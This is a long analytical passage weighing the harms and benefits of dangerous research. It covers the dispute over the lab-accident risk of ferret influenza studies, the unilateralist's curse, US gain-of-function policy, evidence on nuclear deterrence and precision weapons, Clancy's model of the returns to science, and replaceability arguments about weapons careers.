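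A better reason to single out weapons research is that military rivalry can push people to test a discovery despite the risk of catastrophe. The p in the formula for net effect covers what happens after a discovery as well as the discovery itself. Bostrom imagines that the calculations of the 1940s had left a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that another ten years of study would have resolved the doubt. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would not wait. Civilian scientists also compete, but losing to a rival laboratory is much less serious than losing a war.

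Bostrom's warnings cover civilian as well as military work. He says people shouldn't work on biological weapons or on laser enrichment of uranium, which has an obvious civilian use but could make nuclear material easier to produce. He also tells them to think twice before speeding up machines that synthesise DNA. So the 2015 entry was right to warn people off some weapons research, but a warning addressed only to weapons researchers won't reach many of the people who most need it.

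### Expected deaths from a year in the laboratory

For most research, p is a guess. For the ferret experiments, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) tried to estimate it from accident records. Their paper, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, defended a pause that the American government had just placed on new funding for such work. They called their calculation illustrative and invited others to challenge the numbers.

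One estimate of the chance that a laboratory accidentally causes a pandemic starts with how often staff are infected. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, had reported four infections over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. The estimate multiplies this rate by the chance that one infected worker would start an uncontainable outbreak, which one simulation put at 10 to 20 per cent and simpler models put at 5 to 60 per cent. Using the wider range, the chance of causing a pandemic is roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year.

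Lipsitch and Inglesby then estimated how many people would die. Past influenza pandemics had infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population, and about seven billion people were alive at the time of the estimate. Bird flu had killed nearly 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, while a much milder version might kill 1 per cent. They put the toll at 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The lower figure looks like a mistake. If 24 per cent of seven billion people were infected and 1 per cent of those died, the toll would be about 17 million, and only a number close to that fits their next step.

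Multiplying the chance of a pandemic by its death toll gives between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. This is an average that includes rare disasters, and almost every laboratory-year would cause no deaths. A second set of records, from the government's infectious disease laboratories, showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one per hundred full-time worker-years. That gave a higher range, from 10,000 to more than 10 million expected deaths per worker-year.

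Lipsitch and Inglesby gave reasons why these figures might be too high or too low. Most work of this kind takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the accident rate look too low, and some countries have laxer standards than the United States.

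Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), replied with a calculation for his own laboratory. None of the infections in the American records involved a virus, so he put the risk at less than one infection per 70,000 worker-years. He then assumed that sealed cabinets, experienced staff and working in pairs made his laboratory ten times safer, though he conceded that nobody had measured this. In his calculation, vaccination cut the remaining risk by 65 per cent, and antiviral drugs cut what was left by 80 per cent. For the ten people with access, he expected less than one infection every million years.

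He reduced his estimate of the chance of onward spread by equally large factors. A vaccinated and treated worker would give off a hundred times less virus, quarantine would cut transmission by another factor of a hundred, and viruses adapted to ferrets would spread at most half as well among people. He concluded that an infection that spread to others would happen far less often than once in 33 billion years, and pointed out that the Earth is only about five billion years old.

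| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a staff infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.0001% | 2,000 |
| Chance that an infection spreads, highest estimate | 60% | 0.003% | 20,000 |
| Chance of both, per laboratory-year | about 0.12% | 1 in 33 billion | 40 million |

The two sides' estimates thus differ by a factor of about 40 million, before counting their disagreement about how many people a pandemic would kill. The two reductions, each by a factor of 100, account for a factor of 10,000 of that difference, and neither is based on measurements of how workers in such a laboratory would transmit such a virus.

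Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) disputed most of the steps in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*. Zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate as high as 3/2,044, or about 0.15 per cent, not much below their original 0.2 per cent. They called the factor of ten arbitrary. Many of the workers in the accident records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so deducting for these counts them twice. Clinical data suggested that drugs and vaccination together make an infected person perhaps five to eight times less infectious, and only if somebody notices the infection in time.

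Their most damaging point was about accidents outside the laboratory. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff moved dangerous material out of high-containment rooms because they wrongly believed it was harmless. Sealed cabinets, vaccinated workers and quarantine do little good if the virus is in another building where nobody knows about it. Fouchier multiplied the effects of his safeguards together as though each worked independently, but one such mistake can defeat nearly all of them.

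Even a very rare mistake would make the risk far higher than Fouchier's estimate. If staff accidentally sent out live virus once in 100,000 laboratory-years, and one in ten of these accidents started a pandemic, the chance of a pandemic would be one in a million per laboratory-year, about 33,000 times his figure. Similarly, the range of four to eight megatons that scientists predicted for Castle Bravo's yield allowed for uncertainty in the numbers but not for the possibility that they had misunderstood the bomb.

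Fouchier also pointed out that researchers had done a decade of transmission studies without a recorded infection. That record is reassuring, but it is only weak evidence about which of the two estimates is right, because even if ten laboratories had worked for ten years at Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest level of risk, the chance of a pandemic over the whole period would have been only about 11 per cent.

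A third estimate is closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance of a pandemic from accidents in all American research of this type at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent. The article doubles this range to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research is American, giving 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year for the world. These inputs are also rough, but a risk in this range is much more plausible than one accident in 33 billion years.

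### Whether defenders need the knowledge

The ferret studies could still be justified if they protect people from natural pandemics. Fouchier noted that influenza pandemics have arisen in nature about once every 30 years, or a chance of roughly 3.3 per cent a year. If a laboratory's work cut that chance by a hundredth, it would fall by 0.033 percentage points. Assuming that natural and laboratory pandemics are equally deadly, this reduction falls between Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest and highest estimates of the risk from one laboratory. Even a modest benefit could therefore justify the work, so it is important to establish whether the work has any.

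There is some evidence that health agencies use the results. CDC experts wrote that they had sent teams to Cambodia because bird flu viruses there carried mutations identified in the ferret experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that this had happened, but saw no evidence that it led to better decisions. Nobody had identified a pandemic influenza strain before it caused a pandemic. The 2009 pandemic strain lacked a mutation that experts treated as a warning sign, so watching for that mutation could have led them to focus on the wrong viruses.

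They also noticed a tension in Fouchier's defence that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people. This would make an escape less dangerous, but it would also make the experiments a worse guide to human pandemics. If only a quarter of the strains were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter of the original estimate, but health agencies relying on the results would focus on the wrong virus at least three times out of four.

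Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that the benefit of such an experiment is what it adds compared with spending the same resources on safer influenza research, surveillance or treatments. The possibility of unexpected benefits isn't a reason to prefer the experiment, because the alternatives might have them too.

Defenders need some kinds of dangerous knowledge but not others. Teller and Oppenheimer needed to know whether the atmosphere would ignite, and biologists needed to know that a mirror microbe could be disastrous so that they could stop working towards one. Nobody had to create the danger to guard against it in either case. The researchers who experimented with H5N1 bird flu in ferrets argued that they had to create a transmissible strain, because they couldn't otherwise prove that the virus could become transmissible between mammals. But some governments were stockpiling H5N1 vaccines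 before the experiments, and Lipsitch and Inglesby found no discernible effect of the results on preparations afterwards.

### When one team is enough

If a team makes a discovery that nobody should publish, other teams may have made it too, and the secret is safe only if all of them keep it. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When each member of a group can act alone and judges independently whether to do so, whoever is most optimistic about the consequences effectively decides for the group. The group therefore acts too often, even if everyone is careful and means well.

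If each of ten teams has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging the finding safe to publish, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. The chance that at least one publishes is:

**1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 per cent**

If each of 50 teams has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a discovery is harmless to publish, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one team makes this mistake is about 92 per cent. Scientists who trained together and read the same journals may share blind spots, which would make the chance lower. If all the teams always made the same mistakes, it would be only 5 per cent. On the other hand, a scientist who wants credit for a discovery may be more than 5 per cent likely to decide that publishing it is harmless.

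In 1939, Szilard asked other physicists to keep quiet about research relevant to the chain reaction, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. In Bostrom's imaginary history, where a bomb needs only glass and a battery, Szilard has a harder choice. He can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why, and every explanation gives the secret to another person.

The usual remedy is to let the group decide. A scientist who learns that nine other teams made the same discovery and did not publish it should treat that as a reason to doubt their own judgement. If publication needed the support of at least six of the ten teams, and their errors were independent, the chance of wrongly publishing would fall from 40 per cent to about three in a million. Giving everybody a veto would suppress too much harmless work. If each of ten reviewers has a 5 per cent chance of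 blocking a harmless paper, about 40 per cent of harmless papers never appear.

### The American rules

American policy has now taken part of this decision away from individual laboratories. The Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, issued on 20 July (United States Government, 2026), forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. These include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct one. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Simon Wain-Hobson (2026), a long-standing critic of such experiments, reads the ban as covering work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

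A single independent body reviews borderline projects and recommends whether an agency may fund them. The policy also covers surprises like the mousepox result. If a funded experiment turns out to meet the definition, the lead scientist must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such a result can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Whether an experiment meets the definition depends on its likely outcome, not its purpose, although work critical to national security can get a faster review. Purely computational research is mostly exempt, and the White House is to convene a group to monitor the overlap between biology and AI.

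Marc Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for years, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, said it was meant to discourage all research connected with infectious disease. Other specialists warned in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that limits on carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

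Some drawbacks are already visible. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish detailed guidance, and meanwhile 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so few of those seem likely to cause a global catastrophe.

The policy's largest gap is privately funded research. According to the policy itself, Congress would have to pass a law to stop all such research in the United States, and in mid-November the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described further legislation as something for officials to explore. Universities that receive federal life-science funding must report privately funded experiments of this kind every year, but the policy doesn't forbid them. A privately funded team, or one in a country without similar rules, can still do this research after every federally funded laboratory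 has stopped.

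## What military research gives in return

B, the benefit term in the formula for net effect, is still blank. People who work on weapons usually cite protection from attack as the main benefit, and they add that accurate weapons kill fewer bystanders. Their employers also often cite civilian inventions that began with military funding. These are all empirical claims, and researchers have tested most of them.

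### Being able to fight back

Since 2022, Ukraine has been an obvious example for the argument that weakness invites attack. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads. It sent them to Russia, and in return Russia, the United States and Britain promised in Budapest in 1994 to respect its borders. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in Foreign Affairs in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion in 2022. It has not invaded Estonia or Latvia, which are much smaller but belong to NATO.

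The example is complicated. Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine gave up weapons that could have become a deterrent but were not yet a working one. By 2022 Ukraine also had a large army with eight years' experience of fighting in the Donbas, and the United States had been supplying it with Javelin anti-tank missiles since 2018. Russia attacked anyway, apparently expecting to take Kyiv within days.

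Ukraine's conventional weapons failed to deter the invasion, but they helped defeat the advance on Kyiv, and Western air-defence systems have since shot down many missiles aimed at Ukrainian cities. This is good evidence that weapons research can protect people. The engineers who began developing the Javelin anti-tank missile in the 1980s had Soviet tanks in mind, and could not have known that it would help save Kyiv more than thirty years later.

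Russia has weapons researchers too. They designed the missiles that Ukraine has to shoot down, and Russia's nuclear arsenal is a large part of why NATO has not fought on Ukraine's side. When the invasion began, President Putin warned outsiders that interfering would bring consequences they had never seen. Whether a better weapon does good or harm therefore depends largely on who has it and what they want. Forge denies that any weapon is inherently defensive, but even someone who disagrees with him has to ask which government will own the result, and for how long.

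The possible benefit is large. The war killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, so an arsenal that cut the chance of such a year by one percentage point would save about 950 lives a year on average. Nobody can measure a change that small, though. Political scientists have tried hardest to measure the effect of nuclear weapons, which ought to be the biggest.

### Whether nuclear weapons prevent war

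*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) compared pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. Disputes and wars were more likely when only one state had them. When both did, the odds of war were much lower, but the odds of smaller clashes were not. Rauchhaus took this as support for the "stability–instability paradox", the idea that two nuclear-armed states feel freer to engage in minor fights because neither expects the other to risk a major one.

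The estimate implied that two nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war than other pairs. In 2015, Bell and Miller reanalysed the data in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, using methods they considered more appropriate, and found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars and were neither more nor less prone to minor clashes. Pairs with only one nuclear state had more low-level conflict, but no more wars.

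Bell and Miller (2013) say they reproduced the original results from Rauchhaus's data and code, and traced the size of the effect to a computational error. They say the paradox disappeared because, once they accounted for how often two states had clashed before getting nuclear weapons, the weapons no longer seemed to make minor clashes more common.

There was little data to analyse. *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath, 2020) counts each pair of states once a year. Pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons provided 805 observations and no wars. All other pairs provided about 454,800 observations and 62 wars, or roughly one war per 7,300 observations. At that rate, we would expect 0.11 wars in 805 observations, so there would be about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none even if nuclear weapons made no difference.

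That comparison is a bit unfair to deterrence, because most pairs of states, such as Bolivia and Mongolia, have nothing to fight about, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union had plenty. Suppose that, without deterrence, nuclear pairs would have gone to war at ten times the average rate. The expected number of wars is then 1.1, and the chance of no wars is still one in three. That rate would have to be about 27 times the average for the absence of war to be surprising by the usual one-in-twenty standard. Bell and Miller suggest that other things kept the rate down: conventional war between great powers is very destructive, and most nuclear states are not close neighbours.

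When one group in a dataset has no wars at all, the standard statistical technique fails because the larger the effect it assumes, the better the fit, so the estimate can be absurdly large. A common repair amounts, in the simplest case, to adding half an observation to every category. Beiser-McGrath shows that this turns no wars in 805 observations into half a war in 806. Nuclear pairs then look about four and a half times more warlike than other pairs (six times in the paper, which uses rounded figures), the opposite of what the data show. Rainey (2016), in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, found that the same repair often shrinks effects more than even a highly sceptical analyst would. Both the 2.7 million and a finding of no effect depend so heavily on the choice of method that neither deserves much confidence.

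One war can also reverse the result. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought over Kargil in 1999, and the death toll was close to the 1,000 usually required to count a conflict as a war. If the 805 observations had included a single war, nuclear pairs would have had about nine times the war rate of other pairs.

Some later reanalysis, which handles the differences between pairs of states in another way, does find a deterrent effect. In *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) looked at every international crisis from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states were more reluctant to turn to violence, though nuclear states faced crises about as often as other states did. States still developing nuclear weapons got into more crises. This may be because endangered states tend to start such programmes, or because rivals want to act before the bomb is ready, in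 which case the research itself is a source of danger.

Nuclear states may also have moved their fighting to other countries. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict, which earlier datasets had overlooked. If so, part of any peace between the great powers comes from shifting harm to people in other countries, and an estimate of net harm should include their deaths.

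Overall, uncertainty fits the evidence better than either side's position does. By the rule of thumb used earlier for discoveries, no wars in 805 observations is compatible with a yearly risk of up to 3/805, or 0.37 per cent, for each pair. The hypothetical one-in-a-thousand risk in the Soviet bomb example is well below that, so the record can't rule out a danger that would outweigh every war deterrence has prevented.

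Most nuclear weapons researchers today improve or maintain an existing arsenal, and these studies are even less use to them, because the datasets record whether a state has nuclear weapons, not how good they are. There is at least a theoretical argument for research on conventional weapons. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models wars that could become nuclear by accident. In the model, conventional strength affects who is likely to win, and also how long the war lasts and therefore how likely an accident is. This risk may mean that a state needs larger conventional forces to deter an attack, so having nuclear weapons doesn't necessarily make other military research redundant.

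### More accurate weapons

The only benefit that 80,000 Hours conceded in 2015 was that some new weapons are more targeted. Accuracy has clearly improved. In autumn 1944, only about 7 per cent of the American Eighth Air Force's bombs landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. In Vietnam, American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge without destroying it, until a raid with laser-guided bombs brought it down in May 1972. Commanders who can hit a building with one bomb do not need to destroy the district around it.

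It is harder to say how many civilians this saves, partly because governments and outsiders count deaths so differently. The American government reported 473 strikes outside its main war zones between 2009 and 2015, most of them by drones, and put civilian deaths at 64 to 116. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit, estimated 380 to 801. The official count works out to 0.14 to 0.25 civilian deaths per strike, and the Bureau's to 0.8 to 1.7.

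The gap was just as wide in Iraq. In 2017 The New York Times published an investigation of air strikes against Islamic State. Its reporters visited the sites of 103 strikes in the north of the country and found that one in five had killed civilians. The American-led coalition's figure was about one in 157. Nearly all of the coalition's bombs were guided, but many of the deaths came from bad intelligence, and guidance doesn't protect civilians when the bomb is aimed at the wrong house.

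Accuracy is also only one influence on civilian deaths. Larry Lewis, a researcher who had access to classified American data, found that drone strikes in Afghanistan in 2010–11 were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed jets, even though drones can watch a target for hours and carry small, precise missiles. Lewis thought better training could help, so some of the benefit credited to weapons designers depends on the people who use the weapons. It also depends on their intentions. Russia, for example, has used accurate missiles to knock out Ukrainian power stations in winter.

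A weapon that kills fewer civilians per strike can still kill more in total if it is used more often. Critics of drones object that a weapon which puts no pilot at risk and is expected to kill few civilians makes force easier to choose. If a new weapon cuts civilian deaths per strike by three-quarters, fewer civilians die overall unless the number of strikes at least quadruples.

Accurate weapons can lead governments to make attacks they would not otherwise have made. In Pakistan, the United States went from a handful of drone strikes a year in the mid-2000s to about 120 in 2010. It was not at war with Pakistan and is very unlikely to have sent bombers there 120 times, so without drones, many of these strikes would realistically not have happened. For others, the alternative may have been a ground offensive, and when Pakistan's army fought the Taliban in the Swat valley in 2009, around two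 million people fled their homes. Accurate weapons probably do save civilians in wars that governments would fight anyway, but when they make possible a campaign that nobody would otherwise have started, all the civilian deaths in it should be counted among the harms of those weapons.

### Civilian gains from military money

Radar, jet engines, satellite navigation and the internet all owe a great deal to military funding. But a list of successes is weak evidence, because it leaves out the projects that produced nothing and whatever else the money could have bought. Economists have found better evidence by studying how research in general changes when military spending rises.

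According to The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, the United States spent $78.1 billion on defence research and development in 2016, over seven times the total for all other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) asked whether such spending adds to private research or displaces it, using data on industries across the OECD and on individual French firms.

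Governments may favour industries that are already growing, so a simple comparison would mislead. The study therefore used changes in defence research that were predictable from a country's overall military plans. For example, when military budgets jumped after the attacks of September 2001, aerospace firms received more money for reasons largely unrelated to how promising their civilian work was.

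In the 2019 version of their paper, Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led to 5 to 6 per cent more privately funded research in the same industry or firm. A summary by ITIF (2019), an American technology think tank, gives 4.3 per cent for defence research in particular. Because private research budgets are much bigger than military ones, even this smaller percentage comes to roughly one extra private dollar for every public dollar in the United States. Productivity also rose, as did private research in the same industry abroad.

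Those foreign gains belong in B, but they spread in much the same ways as military secrets. A country that learns to make better engine parts from its neighbour's defence contractors may put them in airliners or in fighters. The study also doesn't show that society as a whole gained a dollar of research for every dollar spent. Extra aerospace research may have drawn engineers away from other industries, which a comparison within aerospace would miss.

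The biggest case is the Office of Scientific Research and Development, an American agency that placed more than 2,000 research contracts with companies and universities during the Second World War, worth about half a billion dollars at the time. Its projects included radar, the mass production of penicillin, and early work on the atomic bomb. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) used data on every invention the agency funded and found that technology clusters grew where the work was done. These places gained more high-tech companies and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted permanently towards the fields the agency had funded.

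### Whether civilian funding would have done as well

Civilian money could probably have produced most of these gains. Gross and Sampat attribute the growth of the clusters to firms and researchers gathering in one place and building on each other's work, which can happen without weapons research. Moretti and colleagues use military spending mainly as a convenient source of unplanned variation, and their headline estimate is for government research in general. In the early 1960s, NASA's civilian Apollo programme and the Minuteman missile programme were among the biggest buyers of integrated circuits. Both gave manufacturers a reason to make chips before there was much of a commercial market.

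Civilian programmes on this scale are rare, because legislatures seldom vote as much money for other research as they do for defence research. If a missile project is cancelled, the money may go to a tax cut or a different missile. Defence spending is an indirect way to get advances such as penicillin, and that is a fair objection when deciding how a country should spend $78 billion. But a judgement about whether a given military project does net harm should count its civilian gains in full if nobody would otherwise have paid for them.

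The war was also an unusual time. In a separate paper, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat argue that parts of the agency's approach would still be useful in a crisis, but warn against generalising too far. In the 1940s the government put money into a small research system with plenty of talent to mobilise. Another half a billion dollars for a mature defence industry is unlikely to create a new cluster.

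### All of science, with catastrophe included

The most thorough attempt to weigh benefits against a catastrophic risk covers science as a whole. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asks whether the world would be better off if all science stopped for a year. A pause would delay future gains in income and health, but it would also delay by a year what Clancy calls the "time of perils", when small groups become able to engineer viruses worse than any in nature.

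A simplified version of the model uses one family. A child is born just as the time of perils begins, and in every year from then on everybody has an extra probability d of dying in a biological catastrophe. One more year of science means one more year of this danger. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the cost is 2d lifetimes. The benefits arrive late, and only the grandchild enjoys them. If x is the proportional improvement in the grandchild's life from higher income, and y the improvement from better health, the family breaks even when:

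**2d = x + y**

Clancy estimates that a year of science eventually raises incomes by 0.25 per cent. In the model, a year of healthy life is worth 2 units and well-being rises with the logarithm of income. The extra income therefore adds 0.0025 units a year, so x is 0.0025/2, or 0.125 per cent. World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.338 years annually. Clancy credits science with 56 per cent of that rise, or 0.19 years, so y is 0.19/72.8, or about 0.26 per cent. The break-even d is therefore about 0.19 per cent a year.

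The full model covers everyone and all future years. It assumes that discoveries take 20 years to become technology and another 54 to reach the average person. It also assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much, perhaps through advanced AI, that past trends stop being a guide. A benefit 74 years away therefore counts for less than a quarter of its value, while the danger starts in only 15 years. Even with this timing, which is unfavourable to science, the break-even d is 0.15 per cent, or 0.13 per cent in a version where health improvements gradually slow down. With about eight billion people alive, the lower figure means more than ten million extra deaths a year, comparable to repeating the 2021 toll of COVID-19 every year.

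Clancy estimates the actual danger using a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, who have a good record on short-term questions, debated with specialists. The forecasts on engineered pandemics came from up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts. Clancy made a fair number of assumptions to convert their answers into yearly risks. The table uses the version of the model in which health gains slow.

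| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of dying, per person per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Extra deaths per year | about 170,000 | about 3.1 million |
| Value of a dollar spent on science, compared with giving it to someone earning $50,000 | 68 times | 48 times |
| Extra chance of human extinction per year | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Value of the long-run future above which a pause is better, in years of the world's present well-being | about 19,000 | 95 |

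If one ignores extinction, science does more good than harm under both groups' forecasts. With no time of perils, a dollar spent on science would be worth 69 times the benchmark. That value falls by nearly a third under the experts' forecast and by almost nothing under the superforecasters'.

Newer forecasts of deaths are also far below the break-even level. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI systems reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Some systems have already reached some of those abilities. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI help for lone attackers could cause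 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, roughly a nine-hundredth of the number at which science would do net harm in Clancy's model.

The risk of extinction changes the answer. In the formula B − W − pC, C is now the value of humanity's whole future, and B − W is the value of a year of science before that risk is counted. Clancy's results imply that B − W is about eleven days of the whole world's present well-being if the superforecasters are right about deaths, and about eight days if the experts are. On the experts' figures, the risk to humanity's future is 1 in 4,375, so a pause is better if that future is worth more than 95 years like the present one. Most people would say it is, and so would prefer the pause. On the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth about 19,000 such years.

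The conclusion then depends on whom to believe, and Clancy gives about three-to-one odds in favour of the superforecasters. One reason is that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts, and so presumably understood their arguments, expected less danger. The fifth of experts who were best at this put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1.1 per cent, while the worst fifth put it at 32 per cent. Pessimism also seemed to be a matter of temperament, because the participants most worried about AI also worried more about disasters unrelated to it. The most worried third gave a 0.14 per cent chance of a natural disaster, such as an asteroid strike, killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the least worried third gave 0.01 per cent.

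There is also a small track record from an earlier project, in which experts estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, and there was apparently one. These are sensible reasons to lower the experts' numbers somewhat, but errors about small attacks are a poor guide to errors about extinction, and participants who agree with the crowd will be better at predicting what the crowd thinks.

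Clancy also thinks the pace of science may not matter much to the danger. The crucial discoveries may already have been published, in which case a pause would only delay the benefits. Faster science might also bring defences sooner and shorten the time of perils. Clancy gives each of these possibilities even odds and estimates a chance of about 6 per cent (a quarter times a half times a half) that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

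Clancy distrusts models stretched so far beyond experience, and so does not multiply that 6 per cent by the value of the future. But on a rough calculation, a 6 per cent chance that the experts' extinction risk applies, plus the superforecasters' much smaller risk otherwise, would justify a pause for anyone who values the future at more than about 2,000 years of present well-being. This calculation ignores the possibility that faster science makes extinction less likely, which could reverse the result. Clancy recommends speeding up science and reducing its dangers as two separate projects, which seems reasonable for research in general.

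Clancy's model is less help with weapons research, because it is about average science. Clancy makes an exception for fields with unusually prominent risks, such as gain-of-function research. The break-even figures give a rough threshold for such exceptions. Leaving extinction aside, a field that delivers ordinary civilian benefits for its budget could be about three and a half times as dangerous as average science before it did net harm on the experts' forecast, and about 60 times on the superforecasters'. For a field with half the usual civilian benefits, those multiples would be halved. Research on making viruses more transmissible could plausibly exceed the lower limit, and perhaps the higher one. Research on a better anti-tank missile doesn't make an engineered pandemic more likely, so whether it does net harm depends on who uses the missile and against whom.

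## What difference one researcher makes

Many people who hesitate over a job in weapons research tell themselves that someone else will do it if they don't. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in a 1975 paper, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003). Glover imagines a scientist who is about to start work on better chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that the country would do better not to carry out such research, but correctly points out that another scientist will otherwise take the job. Glover thinks this argument is very hard to answer for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. The argument is also suspicious because it would excuse almost anything, including working as a hired killer or a police torturer, since somebody is always willing to do those jobs.

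In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) used the same observation to give career advice. He imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If she declined, a slightly less efficient person would save nine, so Sophie's contribution is one life a week. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she makes nobody worse off unless she causes more emissions than the engineer she displaced, and she can give away much of her salary. MacAskill puts the arms industry in the same "morally controversial" class as petrochemicals.

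80,000 Hours, which MacAskill helped to found, at first used replaceability as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It backed away from this argument in July 2015, a month before it published its list of harmful jobs. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (80,000 Hours, 2015), the charity apologised for having presented a misleadingly simple view, including the suggestion that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero. It now replied that the employer might not find anyone else, that the person who gets the offer is probably better than the runner-up, and that the runner-up will do something else. Each of these affects the size of the harm, by an amount that can be roughly estimated.

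### How many workers an applicant adds

Someone who starts applying for weapons jobs slightly increases the supply of people willing to do them. In the standard economic model, this lowers pay by a tiny amount. At the lower pay employers hire a little more, and a few other workers leave for different jobs. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) uses this model to ask how many jobs one extra applicant creates. The answer is between zero and one:

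**Extra jobs = D / (D + S)**

D is how strongly employers' hiring responds to pay, and S is how strongly other workers respond to it. If they are equal, the applicant adds half a job. In banking or consulting, where people can easily take their skills elsewhere, S is large and the applicant probably adds less than half a job. The number is close to zero where a licence or quota fixes the number of places, and close to one for specialists so rare that employers hire anyone good enough.

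The figure of three-tenths of a person is an average over many applicants. Most make no difference, but occasionally one leads an employer to create a post.

Glover makes a related point about harms that are too small to notice. In his example, a hundred bandits enter a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one villager's lunch, each has obviously done harm. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that we should count each bandit's harm as a fraction of the total rather than as zero.

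One researcher's share of a harm can be very small. In the notes for Pomona College's 2019 ethics course *Making No Difference*, a student called Emma objects that a tiny share may not be enough to make anybody's action wrong. But a tiny share of a huge harm can still be substantial. More than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb, which took four years to build after Hiroshima. If progress had depended only on the total amount of labour, losing one average worker would have delayed the bomb by about three and a half minutes. If each year in which both sides have the bomb caused 100,000 expected deaths, a figure invented for illustration, that delay would prevent about two-thirds of an expected death.

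Economists have few good estimates of D and S for particular occupations, and none that settle the matter for weapons scientists. One relevant case is the arrival of mathematicians from the former Soviet Union in the American job market after 1991. The new competition had a large effect on that market, but Clancy reports in *How common is independent discovery?* that the total number of papers hardly changed. One would expect this if universities had a roughly fixed number of posts and the newcomers mostly displaced other people.

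One researcher might make a large difference to a defence laboratory, because these laboratories recruit from a small pool. For most of their classified work, for example, American nuclear weapons laboratories need citizens who can get a security clearance, which excludes many of the foreign scientists who finish doctorates in the United States. A laboratory that fills a post after a year's vacancy gains almost a whole worker, while one with a fixed budget and a queue of good applicants gains very little from a new hire. Shortages differ so much between specialisms that a candidate would learn more by asking how long the post has been vacant than from a figure for the whole sector.

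### A recruit and a runner-up

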